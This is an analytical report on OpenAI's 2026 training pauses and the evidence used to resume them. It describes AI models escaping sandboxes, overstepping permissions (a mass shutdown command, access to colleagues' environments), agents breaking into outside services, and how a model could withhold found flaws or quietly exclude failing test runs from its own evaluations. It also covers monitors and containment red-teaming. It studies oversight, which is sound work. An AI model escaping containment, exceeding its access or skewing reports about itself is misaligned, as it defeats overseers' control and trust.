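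Another commenter suggests that the developer discard the model and train a new one by a different method, using the detector only to decide whether to accept the result. This is less likely to teach a model to evade the detector, because no model is trained to pass it. Suppose the detector misses 10% of scheming models and never rejects an honest one. If half of the methods the developer might try produce scheming models, a model that passes has about a 9% chance of scheming. If 95% of them do, the chance rises to about 66% with the same detector.

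The developer therefore needs some idea of how often its methods go wrong, and the halted model is part of the evidence. If that model was scheming, the developer has reason to expect similar methods to produce another scheming model, and should change more than a few details of them before it trains a replacement.

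## The evidence that ended the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of the work on its most capable models three times in 2026, and each time it decided for itself that the evidence was good enough to resume. The kind of evidence changed from one pause to the next, and by September AI agents were producing an important part of it.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | Main grounds for restarting | When OpenAI explained the restart |
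|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before July | The model got around its sandbox during internal use | Staff access to the model | Replays of past incidents under new monitoring | 20 July, weeks after access resumed |
| July and August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Some tool use, two weeks of training, and the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and smaller training runs | 18 August and 1 September |
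| September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Attacks on the sandboxes by AI agents, repairs, and the removal of internet access | 23 October, 22 days after training resumed |

### The long-horizon model

The first of these pauses involved an OpenAI model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task from the staff's early use of the model. They told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public project it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

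In another task, the model got past a security check while trying to recover other systems' private solutions. It did not hide this misconduct. It described what it was doing in its written reasoning and in its comments to the user.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model but kept training it as part of the remedy. The model had tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it to remember them. The company also built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately.

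To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to shut down, which timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments. A stricter reviewer might have rated these attempts by the damage they could have caused.

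A small set of replays also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the safeguards had caught all 30 serious attempts they faced, they could still be missing almost one in ten, at 95% confidence. And OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these same incidents in mind, so the replays are weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. The weeks of renewed use that followed are better evidence about those. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in that time, though it was relying on the new monitor to notice any.

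The model was only the subject of these tests, so the evidence was not circular. The main limit of the evidence was that it covered only internal use by staff. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

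Before this work could resume, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes and tighter network controls. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. An engineer can confirm that such measures are in place without trusting any model, but judging whether they are strong enough is harder.

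OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it sought evidence from smaller runs. It announced this on 18 August, before the restart, which was good practice because outsiders then knew what kind of evidence to expect. But OpenAI named only the topics, such as model behaviour and alignment, and did not say what results would have kept the run on hold.

OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. *Path to Astra*, its post of 1 September, attributes the decision to new safety and security requirements. OpenAI also reported that Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just refused one of its actions. However, the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI did not explain what the smaller runs had shown about how those versions would behave, which was the part of the argument that depended most on judgement. OpenAI was still holding back some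 smaller experimental runs.

In the same post, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where it had put no earlier model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on them than Sol. In tests led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks on both. These results could be accepted without trusting Astra, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake a working attack.

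OpenAI made the designation four days after restarting the large run, so it could not use the designation to decide whether to restart. The delay may have had little practical effect, since the company had been applying its strictest security rules to Astra on the assumption that it might be Critical.

### What outsiders saw that summer

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a pilot review of its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, including the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several weaknesses but had not verified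 OpenAI's later repairs to its production safeguards.

The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and did not assess the changes then under way, which were part of OpenAI's grounds for restarting. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version was only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in some previous evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

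The outside reviewers had unusually deep access and gave OpenAI their opinion of one of its main safeguards. But they did not review the decision to resume training, so a reader of the summary could not use it to judge that decision.

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Models practise tasks in these environments during training. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

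Pausing an environment is narrower than halting a model, because the model can keep training in other environments. If the fault is in how the environment connects to the outside world, engineers can check the repair directly, but repairing one environment will not be enough if the model has learned to look for ways out.

### The September restart

OpenAI's August safeguards were tested on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake. According to The Tribune, OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart on 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September.

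In August, OpenAI had described network controls that should keep a model off the internet even if one service or piece of work was compromised. Such a design should also have withstood a single configuration error. Either the design had a gap or OpenAI had not yet applied it everywhere, which is possible because in August it had only started putting the new requirements in place. A model reached the internet 23 days after the largest run restarted. The incident shows that the safeguards across OpenAI's research environments were weaker than the August description suggested. It does not show that restarting the run was a mistake, since the run may have had nothing to do with it.

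OpenAI made bigger changes this time. It barred internet access for frontier training and moved the work into offline environments, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found flaws in open-source software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these let agents leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

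OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the August pause, but the September agents still found previously unknown flaws. Some may have been new, since OpenAI had been changing its systems, and the stronger agents may have found others that weaker attackers could not. Even so, anyone who had concluded in August that no serious flaws remained would probably have been wrong.

### Whether the paused models tested their own containment

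OpenAI describes the attackers as "our strongest models". The pause applied to its "most capable models", and OpenAI did not resume internal use of its frontier models until 1 October. The wording suggests, but does not establish, that the attackers were the paused models. An agent has to run and use tools to attack a sandbox, so OpenAI may have made an exception to the pause for red-teaming, used strong models that the pause did not cover, or done some of the testing before the pause or after it ended.

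It therefore seems likely that some of the paused models helped to test their own containment. This does not establish whether the research model that had reached the internet was one of them. That model would have been a tempting choice because it had already found a way out, but it also had the clearest record of misconduct.

The agents' identity hardly matters for the flaws they reported. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. After OpenAI reported the flaw, they released updated versions and published a record of it. People outside OpenAI could therefore confirm this finding without knowing which model had made it or trusting OpenAI's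 account, but they could not confirm the flaws in OpenAI's own services this way.

The campaign could also have gone badly for OpenAI, and in part it did, which makes it more informative than asking a model for a persuasive case. But agents might report some flaws to earn trust, so the reports are not strong evidence that the agents disclosed every flaw they knew about.

### The routes that OpenAI did not find

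OpenAI also said that, in the campaign, it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This conclusion depends on how well the agents searched and whether they reported everything they found.

The claim is also narrow. Only a way out that was both easy to use and hidden from the monitors would contradict it. OpenAI worded the claim carefully, and it leaves open the possibility that its agents could find an easy way out that the monitors would notice, or a hidden one that takes skill or patience to use.

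An easy route that the monitors can see may be an acceptable risk if someone stops the agent in time. Safety then depends on the monitoring, so the developer needs separate evidence that it works. The METR and Redwood review could have supplied some of that evidence if the reviewers had returned to test the repaired system before the restart.

A hidden but difficult route is more worrying, because difficulty depends on the model. The long-horizon model needed an hour to get past a sandbox that its predecessors could not get past. Training is supposed to produce a more capable model, so the next run could produce one that can use a route that was too hard for the red team. The developer would have to repeat the search as training went on, using an attacker at least as capable as the model in the sandbox.

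There is a way to estimate how many flaws a search has missed. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that one team of agents finds 20 flaws and a separate team finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second team rediscovered 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all flaws, the total is

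15 / 0.6 = 25

The teams found 23 different flaws between them, so about two remain. If they had found only five of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 15 / 0.25, or 60. They would have found 30 of those and missed the other 30.

| Flaws found by both teams | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | About 10 |
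| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams of agents running the same model will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate of how many remain too low. The estimate would also exclude any flaws that both teams deliberately left out. For the estimate to be useful after a halt, the developer would need at least one team that did not use the halted model, preferably one made up of people or running another company's model.

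Removing internet access supports the restart more strongly than any of these estimates do. Engineers can inspect the connections directly, and a sandbox with no outside connection has fewer routes to check. They still have to look for unintended connections, but this is a smaller task than searching an online system.

### What the public could check

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and published its explanation on 23 October, so outsiders learned most of the grounds for the decision three weeks after training had restarted. Some delay was reasonable, because describing a security flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. But an earlier summary of the argument for restarting, without details of the flaws, would have carried much less risk.

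When OpenAI resumed training, it was also still reviewing what its models had done since the Hugging Face break-in. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The unfinished review does not make it wrong to restart, especially in an offline environment, where the same activity should be much harder.

The September evidence mainly supports the claim that the safeguards were adequate. Cutting a model off from the internet limits what it can do, but does not make it less inclined to look for a way out. A better sandbox also does not show that the next model will be safe to use outside it. OpenAI's alignment tests are relevant to those questions, but the case it described for the October restart was mostly about containment.

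As far as is known, the models in these pauses were only test subjects and tools for finding flaws, which makes the pauses an easier test than some future halts will be. If a developer had to show that a much larger training run would not produce a scheming model, a halted model would have more chances to influence the argument.

The pauses were also voluntary and short. OpenAI could end them whenever it was satisfied, and it had commercial reasons to want them over. No outsider had to approve the restarts, so the pauses cannot show whether the same evidence would have persuaded an independent judge. They do show that a company will stop some of its work after an incident and can make useful repairs in two weeks. No one knows whether a company would keep a halt in place for a year because the evidence was inconclusive.

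### Models that help with their own evaluations

A model can influence the evidence about itself even when training has not been halted. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations. The company acknowledged that this could let a misaligned model influence the systems meant to measure it.

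Debugging can involve deciding which results count. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 200 test runs, a rate of 5%. While repairing the test software, it marks eight of those ten runs as technical failures and removes them. The rate falls to 2 in 192, or about 1%, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Each removal might look reasonable, since test runs often fail for technical reasons. A developer can guard against this by keeping all the original runs and having someone who does not use the model review every exclusion.

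The METR investigation that used Sol to study an attack by other Sol agents had a similar weakness, as did the Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4.8 monitored agents running the same model. In all these cases, readers know about the problem because the people responsible disclosed it. If a developer used a model to debug its own tests and did not disclose it, readers might not be able to tell from the report.

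Hiring an outside firm does not necessarily remove the problem. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would test its defences using OpenAI's own models. The researchers may find flaws that OpenAI's staff would not have looked for, but a blind spot in the models could affect both groups.

### Rules for later training runs

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to make such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new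 level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of incidents in which a model was misaligned. Including investigations is useful because a developer would have to explain what went wrong before continuing. The guidelines are not yet binding, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

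OpenAI gave a broader account of its procedures on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safety cases, a safety review at each stage from training to release, and oversight within the company and by its board. It also describes continuous red-teaming by OpenAI's strongest models, so the method that supported the October restart is becoming a routine part of how the company protects its training runs.

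Agents that attack the sandboxes every day can find a configuration error soon after someone makes it, whereas a campaign that begins after an incident comes too late. But if the strongest model is always the attacker, it will often attack the sandbox that holds it or its successor. The next time that model sets off a halt, much of the developer's existing evidence about containment may have come from the halted model.

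In the safety case, the developer could record which model produced each finding, which tools that model had written, and who had checked the result without those tools. After a halt, staff could then tell which evidence still stood and which they had to reproduce. Otherwise, they might have to reconstruct those records during the halt, under pressure to restart and perhaps with the halted model's help.
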